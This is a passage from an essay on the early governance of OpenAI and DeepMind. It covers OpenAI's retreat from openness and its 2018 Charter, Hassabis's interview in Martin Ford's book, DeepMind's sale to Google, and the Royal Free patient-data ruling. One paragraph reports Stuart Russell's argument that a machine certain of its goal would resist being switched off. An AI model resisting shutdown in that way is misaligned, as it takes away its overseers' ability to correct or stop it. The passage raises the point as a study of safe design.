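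That suggests a compromise in which a laboratory publishes freely while its systems are weak and stops when they become dangerous. Bostrom considered this and pointed out that if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness today does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI later. That guarantee was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

### The email of January 2016

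The founders had chosen this compromise in private before Bostrom's paper appeared. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". The bylaws the directors adopted in January contain no such clause, though the board could still have blocked a release under its general powers.

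On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. In the same email he warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety, and pointed Musk to a critical essay, Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied the same morning. Early published copies concealed Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives his name as the sender.

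Sutskever largely accepted the objection. He reasoned that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. It would therefore make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk replied, "Yup".

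OpenAI published the exchange on 5 March 2024, more than eight years later, to answer a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. Musk's reply was only one word, but he raised no objection, so the exchange is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that he knew the mission did not require giving AGI away.

The email is less helpful to OpenAI on what everyone else had reason to believe. Donors, recruits and journalists had the announcement, in which the founders encouraged publication and gave no hint that they expected to do less of it. The remark about recruitment does show that the founders expected one of their reasons for sharing to weaken over time. It is not enough evidence to conclude that openness was just a way to attract scientists, because a laboratory can publish both to attract people and because it thinks publishing is right. Bostrom observed that researchers' wish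 to build a reputation gives any employer in the field a reason to be open.

### What the Charter kept, qualified and dropped

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles it had developed over the previous two years. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it on 10 April. Eight days later Jack Clark (2018), speaking for OpenAI, told a congressional committee that the document "governs" how the organisation approached its mission. The Charter was a public statement of policy, separate from the certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers often call a charter.

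The Charter kept the promise to benefit everyone and made it the whole mission, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It also defined AGI, a term that the announcement had not used, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". In 2015 the founders had wanted AI itself to be broadly distributed, as an extension of individual human wills, but the Charter promised broadly distributed benefits instead. This change turned Sutskever's private reading of "open" into public policy, since a company could keep its system entirely secret and still distribute the benefits, for instance by selling cheap access to it.

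In its Charter, OpenAI plainly qualified its promise to publish. It said it was still publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter was public seven months before Ford's book of interviews came out. The reasons OpenAI gave turned out to be incomplete, because the Charter did not mention keeping secrets from competitors. By March 2023 Sutskever was saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping technical details private (Fortune, 2023).

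The Charter dropped the promise to share patents and the line about financial return, and it doesn't contain the word "nonprofit". In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would try to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. An organisation that will never have investors has less need to say this. Given how little money the filings show OpenAI had left that year, the passage looks like preparation for the company it created in 2019.

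OpenAI's tax filings changed more slowly. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the mission descriptions in each year's return, which the IRS can use to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. The 2018 filing dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The phrase about financial return was still in the 2023 filing but not the 2024 one, as Gioino (2026) also found in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. By 2024, OpenAI had been running a company with investors for five years.

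OpenAI also made a surprising new promise in the Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise addressed Bostrom's worry about races, because a leader that expects help from its closest rival can spend six months on safety without losing its lead. It went further than anything DeepMind had promised in public.

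But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and would settle the details case by case. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, which belonged to Google, the company Musk had wanted OpenAI to counterbalance. It is hard to imagine the founders handing over their work to DeepMind. In the same document OpenAI insisted that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which committed it to joining the race it said it feared.

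The Charter states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests, and the nonprofit's directors owed duties to its charitable purpose under Delaware law. The Charter doesn't explain how anyone could enforce its more specific commitments, such as the one to stop competing, and it doesn't prevent OpenAI from replacing them. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI's company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, contains a newer list. The list has no promise to stop competing with anyone, only an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

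## Martin Ford's interview with Demis Hassabis, 2018

In 2018, the year OpenAI published its Charter, Hassabis explained DeepMind's aims, its sale to Google and its view of AI's risks in an 18-page interview with Martin Ford. Hassabis had good reason to present the company well, and Ford's method let him rewrite his answers before publication.

### How Ford made the book

Ford interviewed 23 people he considered among the most prominent scientists and entrepreneurs in AI. He asked all of them about jobs, the path to AGI and the technology's risks. Each could revise and expand the edited transcript of their interview before publication.

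The main gain is accuracy, because a researcher can correct a muddled explanation before it reaches print and can't complain afterwards of being misquoted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google, had such a complaint about a 2017 interview, after which people thought he wanted to throw out backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. He told Ford that he had been talking about how the brain works and that the published version left out the context.

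However, interviewees can also remove anything they regret saying. An executive who saw in a draft a remark like Suleyman's "That's what I said to Larry" might well cut it. Ford does not mark which passages the interviewees changed, so readers can't tell spontaneous answers from prepared ones.

At least one of Hassabis's answers looks prepared. He told Ford that people should keep "meaningful human control" over AI applications and use them for "socially beneficial purposes". *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), which announced a new research unit on DeepMind's website in October 2017, contains the same sentence with one extra word. Hassabis may have known it by heart, or someone may have added it during the revision. Readers would have taken it for conversation, though repeating company policy is not dishonest.

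Ford remarked on Google's "outsized influence" in the field. According to the biographies in his book, seven of the interviewees had ties to Google or its parent company. Hassabis, Hinton, Jeff Dean, Fei-Fei Li and Ray Kurzweil still worked there, while Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller had left.

The count leaves out people who advised DeepMind. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society*, the outside advisers to DeepMind's new research unit included two of Ford's interviewees, Bostrom and James Manyika, the chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute. Gourley, who interviewed Ford about the book, listed Manyika as a "DeepMind Fellow". Including these two, nine of the 23 interviewees had some connection to Google or DeepMind. Advising a company is a weaker tie than working for it, but readers weighing Bostrom's opinion of DeepMind would have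 wanted to know about his role, which his biography in the book doesn't mention.

Raschka (2020), in *Book Review*, found the mix of people from universities and industry refreshing, though many of the academics belonged to both groups. Hinton, Li and Yann LeCun each held a university title and a senior post at Google or Facebook.

### What the other interviewees said about the two laboratories

None of the 23 interviewees came from OpenAI's leadership. Ford admitted that any such list was subjective and did not explain the omission. Sutskever was an obvious candidate. He was one of two Hinton students who won the 2012 image-recognition contest that made neural networks famous. Hinton told Ford how they won, but neither Hinton nor Ford mentioned Sutskever's name or his job at OpenAI.

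Ford seems to have seen OpenAI as a different kind of organisation from DeepMind. In his introduction he called DeepMind "the largest and best funded initiative geared specifically toward AGI". In his conversation with Bostrom he described OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies AI safety, as "think tanks" working on how to control advanced AI. That was a reasonable guess, since OpenAI was a nonprofit that talked a lot about safety. But think tanks don't usually build the technology they study, and later in the same conversation Bostrom named OpenAI as the other group, besides DeepMind, "overtly working towards AGI".

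Bostrom spoke well of both laboratories' safety work. DeepMind's safety group held joint research seminars with his institute at Oxford, and OpenAI employed a number of safety researchers. He also repeated to Ford his view that whoever comes close to building a superintelligence should be able to pause for six months or more. Neither man mentioned that DeepMind could pause for that long only if Google agreed, and OpenAI only if its funders kept paying.

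When Ford asked whether AGI was feasible, Hinton said it was, and pointed out that OpenAI already had a system that played sophisticated computer games as a team. He expected advanced intelligence to come from communities of systems. Although he was a vice president at Google, he doubted that anyone would achieve DeepMind's central goal, the single general-purpose machine that Hassabis wanted. He called this a matter of "Demis and me having different predictions about the future".

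The other scientists mostly judged the laboratories by their research. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought DeepMind and OpenAI were both going in the right direction by teaching programs to act in virtual worlds, and stressed that this was not short-term research. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was less impressed by DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength at three board games in less than 24 hours. He saw it as the vindication of an existing approach. AlphaZero could look 20 or 30 moves ahead in a game where it could see every piece, but 30 steps would take a robot only a few milliseconds into the future, because even typing a paragraph requires a person to send tens of millions of commands to the muscles.

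Dean, who ran Google's AI research outside DeepMind, explained the most about how DeepMind fitted into the company. He told Ford that DeepMind had a structured plan to solve a series of problems that might lead to AGI. His own researchers took a "more organic" path and often worked directly with the teams behind Search, Translate and Gmail, but many also wanted to build generally intelligent systems. Google was therefore paying for two large research groups with overlapping goals.

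Ford also asked Dean what would happen if a small team, "maybe at Google", developed AGI and ended up making decisions for everyone. Dean said there might be a place for regulation if experts informed it, and pointed to the AI principles Google had published. He did not mention DeepMind's ethics board, whose reported purpose was to control AGI. The printed interview with Hassabis contains no similar question, though he ran the team that was most openly trying to build AGI.

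### The sale as Hassabis told it

Hassabis told Ford that DeepMind "had no plans to sell", partly because the founders thought no big company would understand its value until it had products. In 2013, Alan Eustace, who ran search and research at Google, emailed unexpectedly. Larry Page had heard about DeepMind from some of its investors and wanted to talk.

This is credible as an account of what the founders intended before 2013, and it fits Hodson's view that Hassabis did not need to sell. But the founders could have expected no good offers without having decided to refuse one. Hassabis also left out DeepMind's serious talks with Facebook in late 2013, so readers would have assumed that only Google was interested.

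He then said the sale "wasn't to do with money", because DeepMind's investors were willing to put in more to keep it independent. Yet he had just explained that Google's computing power and its ability to build a much bigger team, both of which cost money, would let DeepMind carry out its mission much faster. The claim makes sense if he meant that the founders did not sell to get rich or to avoid running out of cash, and that may well be true. Ford did not ask how much the investors had offered. To match what Google could provide, they would have needed to offer far more than DeepMind had raised until then.

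If DeepMind sold itself to Google to move faster, as Hassabis said, it would need Google's computers and money for salaries for as long as it wanted to keep that pace. It would also need more of both as research became more expensive.

According to Hassabis, Google "agreed to give us autonomy as to our research roadmap and our culture" and let DeepMind stay in London. He said the company was based there partly because the city had good universities and few ambitious competitors for their graduates, and partly because he thought people outside Silicon Valley should have a say in how the world uses AI and shares the proceeds.

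A research roadmap covers which problems the scientists work on, but not the size of the budget, who sells the results, or whether DeepMind can refuse to hand over a finished system. Hassabis told Ford that Google was already using a good deal of DeepMind's work. WaveNet, which turns text into natural-sounding speech, was in the Google Assistant on Android phones. Other DeepMind systems saved energy in Google's data centers, extended phone battery life and recommended items in the Google Play store. DeepMind had also opened an office in California next to the Google teams it worked with.

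Hassabis offered these examples as proof that general algorithms are useful everywhere. They support that claim, and they also show that DeepMind could choose its own research while being part of Google's product business. The interview gives no hint that DeepMind's leaders were negotiating with Google for more independence in 2018.

Hassabis ended his list of Google's concessions with the ethics board "concerning our technology", and called the decision "very unusual but very prescient of them". He was crediting Google with foresight, although reports in 2014 had described the board as DeepMind's demand. Both could be true, since Google may have seen the value of a board that DeepMind proposed. Hassabis said only that Google had "agreed to have" a board, not that it was active in 2018 or had ever reviewed anything. He also left out the ban on military use, which later accounts list among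 the conditions of the sale.

### What Ford asked and did not ask

Ford's next question was why Hassabis had chosen London. He did not ask who sat on the ethics board, whether it had met or what it could stop. More than four years after the sale, the public still did not know. Ford speaks 27 times in the printed interview. Three of his turns are about machine consciousness and only two are about Google, asking why DeepMind had sold itself and how closely it worked with Google's other AI teams. He may have asked more, since the editors or Hassabis could have cut questions along with answers.

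Ford did challenge Hassabis on other subjects. He objected that young children don't seem to learn mainly by practising for rewards, the kind of learning DeepMind favored. When Hassabis called for a ban on autonomous weapons, Ford replied that people had used chemical weapons despite a ban. He also said that creating an economy that worked for everyone was a "staggering political challenge." He was interested in the technology and its effects on society, and mostly treated DeepMind's ownership as background.

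While asking about the risks of AGI, Ford said he knew that Bostrom was "on DeepMind's advisory board". Hassabis did not correct him. The statement was loosely true, but readers who had read about the ethics board ten pages earlier could easily have misunderstood it.

Bostrom was one of six outside advisers, called Fellows, to DeepMind Ethics & Society, the research unit that Legassick and Harding had announced. According to the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017), the others were Manyika, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten and the climate expert Christiana Figueres.

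When the unit launched, Temperton (2017) explained in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that it was separate from the ethics board. The board dealt with AGI, while the unit would study the effects of AI on society and publish all its research online. The Fellows had not signed non-disclosure agreements, and Coyle told Temperton, "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere".

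The fellowship is enough to explain the remark, and Ford offered no evidence that Bostrom also belonged to the ethics board. But the board's membership was secret, so an outsider could not rule out that he did.

The Fellows were publicly named and free to speak, but Silicon Republic described their role as giving feedback and guidance. If Hodson's source was right, the ethics board had legal power over AGI. A reader who confused the two would have thought that a philosopher famous for worrying about superintelligence had the power to stop DeepMind from building it.

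### Races, papers and weapons

Ford asked whether China's authoritarian government might give it an advantage in a race to develop AI. Hassabis answered, "I don't think it's a race in that sense". He said he knew the researchers, they collaborated a lot, and the Chinese company Tencent had already built a clone of AlphaGo. He was talking about a race between countries, and did not deny that companies were competing.

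His evidence is weak even for the narrower claim. Tencent's clone shows that published ideas spread, but a company usually copies a rival's program because it wants to keep up. Bostrom repeated to Ford his warning about close races, and Hinton thought countries "would be crazy not to try and keep up". Hassabis himself had sold DeepMind to Google to reach AGI sooner, and it is hard to see why speed would matter so much less to everyone else.

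Bostrom suggested that a race to build AGI would be less dangerous if every competitor expected to benefit greatly no matter who built it first, because each would have less reason to hurry. Hassabis also wanted everyone to share the gains from AI, perhaps through a universal basic income. But he treated this as a problem for economists and society to solve, and offered no commitment from Google.

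Hassabis supported his answer about the race by saying, "We publish papers openly". The remark described DeepMind's practice in 2018 and covered only papers. He did not promise to release code or trained systems, or to keep publishing if the research became commercially valuable. OpenAI had at least stated its intention to share technology in its certificate of incorporation, though with many qualifications.

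Still, readers had good reason to expect DeepMind to keep publishing, if only to recruit scientists. Hassabis told Ford that a paper on an improved AlphaZero would appear soon, and that DeepMind had published its work on eye scans in *Nature Medicine*. He had also cited openness as evidence that there was no race, so if DeepMind published less, readers would have more reason to worry about one.

Hassabis supported a ban on developing and deploying fully autonomous weapons, and said DeepMind had backed the Future of Life Institute's pledge never to develop them. More than 160 companies and 2,400 researchers signed the pledge in July 2018.

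Russell told Ford that human control matters because launching ten million armed drones would take ten million pilots if each drone needed one, but five people in a control room could do it if the drones chose their own targets. A rule requiring human judgment for each attack would remove this danger, at least among the countries that obeyed it.

But much depends on what counts as human control. Bostrom asked Ford to imagine a 19-year-old in Virginia whose job is to press a red button whenever the word "Fire" appears on a screen. A human makes the final decision, yet the system is hardly different from an autonomous one. Hassabis's wording is better than a bare requirement for a human in the loop, because he asked for a "meaningful" level of control and judgment. It is also much narrower than the ban the press had reported in 2015, since it would let a company sell logistics or planning software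 to an army.

### Black boxes and medicine

Ford asked whether people would be able to manage the risks of advanced AI, and Hassabis said he was "very confident". He told Ford that hardly anyone had tried to reverse-engineer AI systems because researchers had only just built ones worth examining. Teams at DeepMind were now making tools to visualise and analyse what went on inside them. Engineers call a neural network a black box when they can see what it does but can't explain how it reaches a particular answer. Hassabis predicted that over the next decade most of these systems would stop being black boxes "in the sense that we mean now", which would help people control them and work out their limits mathematically.

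The argument gives a good reason to expect progress, because the first serious effort on a neglected problem often succeeds, but it does not show that understanding would advance as fast as the systems. If researchers need three years to explain a network, and laboratories are using one a hundred times larger by then, most of the systems in use will still be black boxes. Koller told Ford that most designers of deep learning models had concentrated on accurate predictions, often sacrificing interpretability. Russell said it was still "anyone's guess" why deep networks learned so well from images and sound.

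Russell favored a different approach, in which designers build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because that person probably has information it lacks, whereas a machine certain of its goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hassabis expected safety to come mainly from experiments on working systems, so his confidence depended much more than Russell's on researchers learning in time how those systems work internally.

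Hassabis did not dismiss the worriers entirely, saying that some long-term problems were so hard that people should start on them well before they needed the answers. But he thought many of the fears of people "not working at the coalface" would fade as understanding improved. Readers had to take this largely on trust, since the people closest to the work were also the ones building the systems.

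DeepMind had worked with Moorfields, a London eye hospital, to build a system that read retina scans and recommended referrals for more than 50 eye diseases. Hassabis told Ford that its recommendations were as accurate as those of leading specialists. He expected healthcare to be one of the biggest areas to benefit from AI over the next five years.

He was most excited about science, where he thought AI was "on the cusp" of helping with basic problems. DeepMind was working on protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on the three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. He also mentioned drug discovery, chemistry and the design of new materials, and hoped AI would speed up scientific breakthroughs in some fundamental areas within ten years.

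Other interviewees gave reasons for caution about medicine. Russell doubted that deep learning would work for many important medical applications, because a doctor needs a model of how the body works. Koller, who had just founded a company to discover drugs with machine learning, told Ford that a new drug cost more than $2.5 billion to develop, including failures, and that only around one in twenty candidates succeeded in clinical trials. A program that predicted protein shapes perfectly would help chemists choose what to test, but the trials would still take years. Readers could therefore expect scientific results well before many new treatments.

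### What a reader in 2018 could fairly expect

Hassabis made few outright promises. Most of his statements describe the past or the present, so reading them as expectations assumes that Google's terms still held and that DeepMind would keep behaving as he described. Nothing in the interview gave readers a reason to doubt either assumption. The deadlines in the table are the periods he mentioned, counted from 2018.

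| What Hassabis said | What a reader could fairly expect | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind had no plans to sell | The founders valued their independence and would protect what was left of it | Records of the 2013 negotiations, and what the founders later asked Google for |
| The sale was not about money | Google would pay for long-term research without demanding quick profits | DeepMind's accounts, any revenue targets, and the share of staff working on products |
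| Google granted autonomy over research and culture | DeepMind would choose its own problems and remain a distinct organisation in London | The text of the agreement, and who sets research priorities, approves budgets and moves staff |
| Google agreed to an ethics board | A working board would review DeepMind's most advanced technology | The members' names, the dates of meetings, the board's powers, and a decision that went against Google |
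| AI is not a race between countries | Laboratories would keep collaborating across borders, with little pressure to cut corners | Joint research with Chinese scientists, and release dates and safety tests before and after a rival's launch |
| DeepMind publishes openly | DeepMind would go on publishing its main results | How many major systems have full papers, how long papers are delayed, and who can block them |
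| Governments should ban fully autonomous weapons | DeepMind's work would not go into weapons that attack without human judgment | Google's military contracts and its published rules on weapons |
| Most systems will stop being black boxes | By 2028 engineers could explain how most AI systems reach their answers | Whether researchers can predict a system's failures by examining its internal workings |
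| Protein folding and medicine are close at hand | Patients would benefit by 2023, and science would move noticeably faster by 2028 | Blind comparisons of predicted and measured protein shapes, clinical trials, and the number of hospitals using the tools |

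## Doubts raised in print before 2020

By the time Ford's book came out in November 2018, DeepMind had held British patients' records for three years. A regulator had ruled on how it got them, and a panel of outsiders had asked in print whether DeepMind's promises would hold if Google changed its mind. All of this was available online. The case concerned an app for kidney patients, not AGI, but it was the best public evidence of how DeepMind behaved when its plans affected people who had not agreed to them.

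### The Royal Free records

In July 2015, doctors from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals in Britain's public health service, approached DeepMind about developing software. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app to help staff catch acute kidney injury, sudden damage that often has no early symptoms. The app did not use AI. A standard NHS formula identified worrying blood test results, and Streams sent a doctor or nurse an alert with the patient's earlier results.

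In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, Powles and Hodson (2017) pieced together which patient records the hospitals handed over. Google's British subsidiary signed an eight-page agreement with the trust on 29 September 2015, and the transfer began on 18 November. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer for more than five years, and every blood test from the previous five. They also included emergency and critical-care records, and diagnoses unrelated to kidneys, such as broken bones. The records identified the patients, and nobody had told the patients or asked for their consent.

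DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how much data it involved. Two months later Hodson disclosed the agreement in *Revealed*, a report for New Scientist, and put the number of patients at 1.6 million. Hodson took this to be the number seen at the trust's hospitals each year, but the regulator and DeepMind's own reviewers later gave the same figure as the total over about five years.

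DeepMind and the trust said publicly that the data was for treating kidney injury, but the agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not rule out using AI. DeepMind also promised never to link the records to Google's services, but the agreement, which Google itself had signed, contained no such restriction.

The trust and DeepMind defended the transfer legally as "direct care". Under British guidelines, a surgeon can pass a patient's records to the nurse who takes over after the operation without asking the patient, because the patient would expect it. The trust and DeepMind applied this reasoning to all 1.6 million people in the data. But the trust itself said that acute kidney injury affected a little more than one in six inpatients, so most of those people would never need what Streams offered.

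The trust answered that any patient might develop the condition later, and that staff would then need the patient's history at once. Powles and Hodson replied that the same argument would justify letting DeepMind hold the records of everyone in the NHS. Their reply is very hard to rebut for people who had left the hospital years before or died, but it is weaker for those who were inpatients at the time, because a doctor might well need their old test results within minutes.

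The two organisations also did not consult the data-protection regulator, the health research authority or the medical devices regulator before the transfer. They relied on a self-assessment form about computer security, which around 1,500 other outside organisations had used. NHS Digital approved the form in December 2015, after the records had moved. In July 2016 DeepMind had to stop using Streams for several months until it had registered the app as a medical device.

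DeepMind objected to the paper. *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), published in the same journal as the paper, describes a formal complaint that Dominic King, DeepMind's clinical lead, sent on 15 May 2017, seven weeks before the regulator's ruling.

### The ruling of July 2017

Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on patient confidentiality, had already rejected the main defense. In *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind*, a 2016 letter to the trust, she concluded that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. The trust therefore could not assume that patients had agreed to the sharing.

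On 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free*, 2017). Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, said patients "would not have reasonably expected" anyone to use their information in this way. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the ICO also found that the trust had not shown why the test needed 1.6 million records, and that patients who didn't know about the test had no chance to object.

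Denham asked the trust to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an audit. She did not fine the trust, though the law allowed fines of up to £500,000. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) doubted that she could have, because a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

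Denham ruled against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. Under British law, a data controller decided why and how to use personal information, and a data processor only followed the controller's instructions. Denham treated DeepMind as a processor, so the legal responsibility fell on the trust. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller. They compared it to a company that tracks cars for a rental firm. The firm wants its cars back, but the tracking company decides what data to collect and how to analyse it. The comparison is apt because the trust had hired DeepMind for skills the trust lacked.

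Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* blurred this point by reporting that the regulator had found DeepMind itself handled the data unlawfully. DeepMind mostly did not use the distinction to avoid blame. On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had treated Streams as technology for clinicians rather than something that patients and the public should help to shape. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote.

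By then DeepMind had made real changes. It had replaced the 2015 agreement with a much more detailed contract, published its later contracts and begun consulting patients. Suleyman and King's claim that they had invited outside reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism" was less convincing. DeepMind announced the review panel in February 2016, about two months before the New Scientist report, and the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, after the report. Suleyman and King also reported that Streams saved nurses up to two hours a day, but a year later DeepMind was still waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation.

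The legal argument continued into 2018. The law firm Linklaters, which audited the trust, concluded that the trust's use of Streams was now lawful. That August, Denham (2018) wrote to Caldicott to ask what she thought of the audit's approach to confidentiality. The letter, *Common law duty of confidentiality*, added that Denham understood Caldicott's view "might be quite different".

### A panel that could speak but not decide

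DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel had nine outside reviewers, all unpaid at first, including its chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. According to the panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), DeepMind gave it £50,000 a year, let it hire any experts it liked and asked only for an annual report. The members signed no secrecy agreements and could talk to the press whenever they wished.

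This was far more open than the ethics board, whose members DeepMind would not name. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement and urged other companies that handled sensitive data to copy it.

The panel's first report came out two days after the ICO's ruling and was fairly favorable. A security firm that the panel hired found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. A lawyer found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data. Medical reviewers liked the technology but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce anything new in a hospital. Although the reviewers had access to DeepMind, Quartz's reporter came away from the panel's press briefing with the impression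 that they weren't entirely sure how the company used AI on health data.

The second report was tougher. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how the division would make money. It suggested several possibilities, including profits in other countries, more customers for Google's cloud storage and no profit at all, and urged DeepMind to tell the public which was true. DeepMind had stated on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet a breast-cancer project was going to store scans on Google's cloud. The panel thought the cloud was secure, but pointed out that some people would already see this as a broken promise.

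The reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet or a new chief executive told it to do something it had promised not to do. The law would still apply, but much of what the reviewers admired went beyond the law, and they wondered whether someone could simply end those practices. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments hold even if its owners decided otherwise.

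Mike Bracken, one of the reviewers, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give the members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and vote, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

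Bracken and Huppert both had a point. Directors owe duties to the company and usually keep its secrets, so Bracken's version might have told the public less. But Huppert's panel had no power except to publish, and its independence was limited. From 2018 DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members, and the reviewers agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

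### Google takes over the health team

On 8 November 2018 Google announced its own health division. Five days later Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They called the move a "major milestone" and said that DeepMind had been sold to Google in 2014 partly for access to Google's experience with products for billions of users. Hodson learned through freedom-of-information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice.

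Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would at no stage "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*, Powles called the move "trust demolition". King replied that the data belonged to the hospitals, and that "at this stage" none of the contracts had moved to Google and none would without the hospitals' consent. The Royal Free likewise promised in Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) that "nothing will change without our consent".

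Whether DeepMind broke its promise depends on how one reads it. Once Streams became a Google product, the records in it were plainly associated with one. DeepMind read the promise more narrowly, to mean that Google could not use the records to provide its other services. Contracts backed this narrower promise, and none of the reports from this period shows Google breaking it. But a patient who read Suleyman's words in 2016 would surely have taken them to mean that Google would not be involved at all.

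In September 2019, DeepMind confirmed that the Streams team had joined Google Health and said its partners had been free to decide whether to continue. It named three hospital trusts that would keep working with the team, including the Royal Free. Yeovil District Hospital, which had also signed a contract for the app, was not on the list. The hospitals could refuse because they had contracts, whereas patients had only the public promise to rely on.

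The move ended the panel. DeepMind told the press that the panel concentrated on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported. DeepMind had a point, since a group of NHS experts would have had little to offer an American hospital, but Google could still have kept the panel for the British contracts. In April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent. The announcement that the health team would leave DeepMind came only five months after the panel's warning about Alphabet.

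### Who controlled DeepMind

In a 2019 magazine article, Hodson asked whether Google, which had absorbed the health team on the grounds that combining the work made sense, could do the same with AGI.

Hodson's main disclosure was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the contract that reportedly gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. The agreement, as his source described it, would not have covered Streams, because the phone app didn't use AI. That makes the health transfer easier to understand.

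The article also described pressures that did not appear in Ford's interview. DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services in 2017 but spent £200 million on staff. Researchers wondered whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's cost-cutting finance chief, would turn her attention to them. The founders were approaching the date when they could leave with the full proceeds of the sale, and one source suggested that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years.

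Hassabis had told Ford that DeepMind published its papers openly, but some of Hodson's sources complained of layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind said it had to be careful not to frighten the public about AGI. The sources would not give their names, and DeepMind was still publishing a great deal, but their complaints suggest that the company was already deciding what outsiders should see.

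Hodson was skeptical about the science too. DeepMind's program had taught itself to play Breakout brilliantly, yet it would fail if someone moved the paddle slightly higher. It also relied on a score to measure its performance, and real problems seldom come with one. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google doubted that training programs in simulated worlds would lead to AGI.

Hodson's article seems to have received modest attention from other publications. 9to5Google, a site that covers Google, was interested in what it revealed about the sale, and a petroleum engineering journal reprinted its opening. Futurism stressed the reassuring part, that the safeguards might keep AGI in the hands of Hassabis and his team, but left out the evidence that Google could take over other parts of DeepMind. The 2017 paper on the Royal Free had reached many more people, with coverage by the BBC,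 Wired and The Verge, according to Cambridge LML's *Dr. Powles publishes ‘Google DeepMind and Healthcare in an Age of Algorithms’*. Editors probably found 1.6 million medical records easier to explain than a secret contract about hypothetical technology.

Hodson broke the Royal Free story, co-wrote the academic paper and wrote the article on DeepMind's governance, so much of the criticism before 2020 came from one journalist. Two public officials examined the same facts about patient data and agreed with him on the main point, but nobody comparable had checked his account of the ethics board.

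### Google's nine-day council

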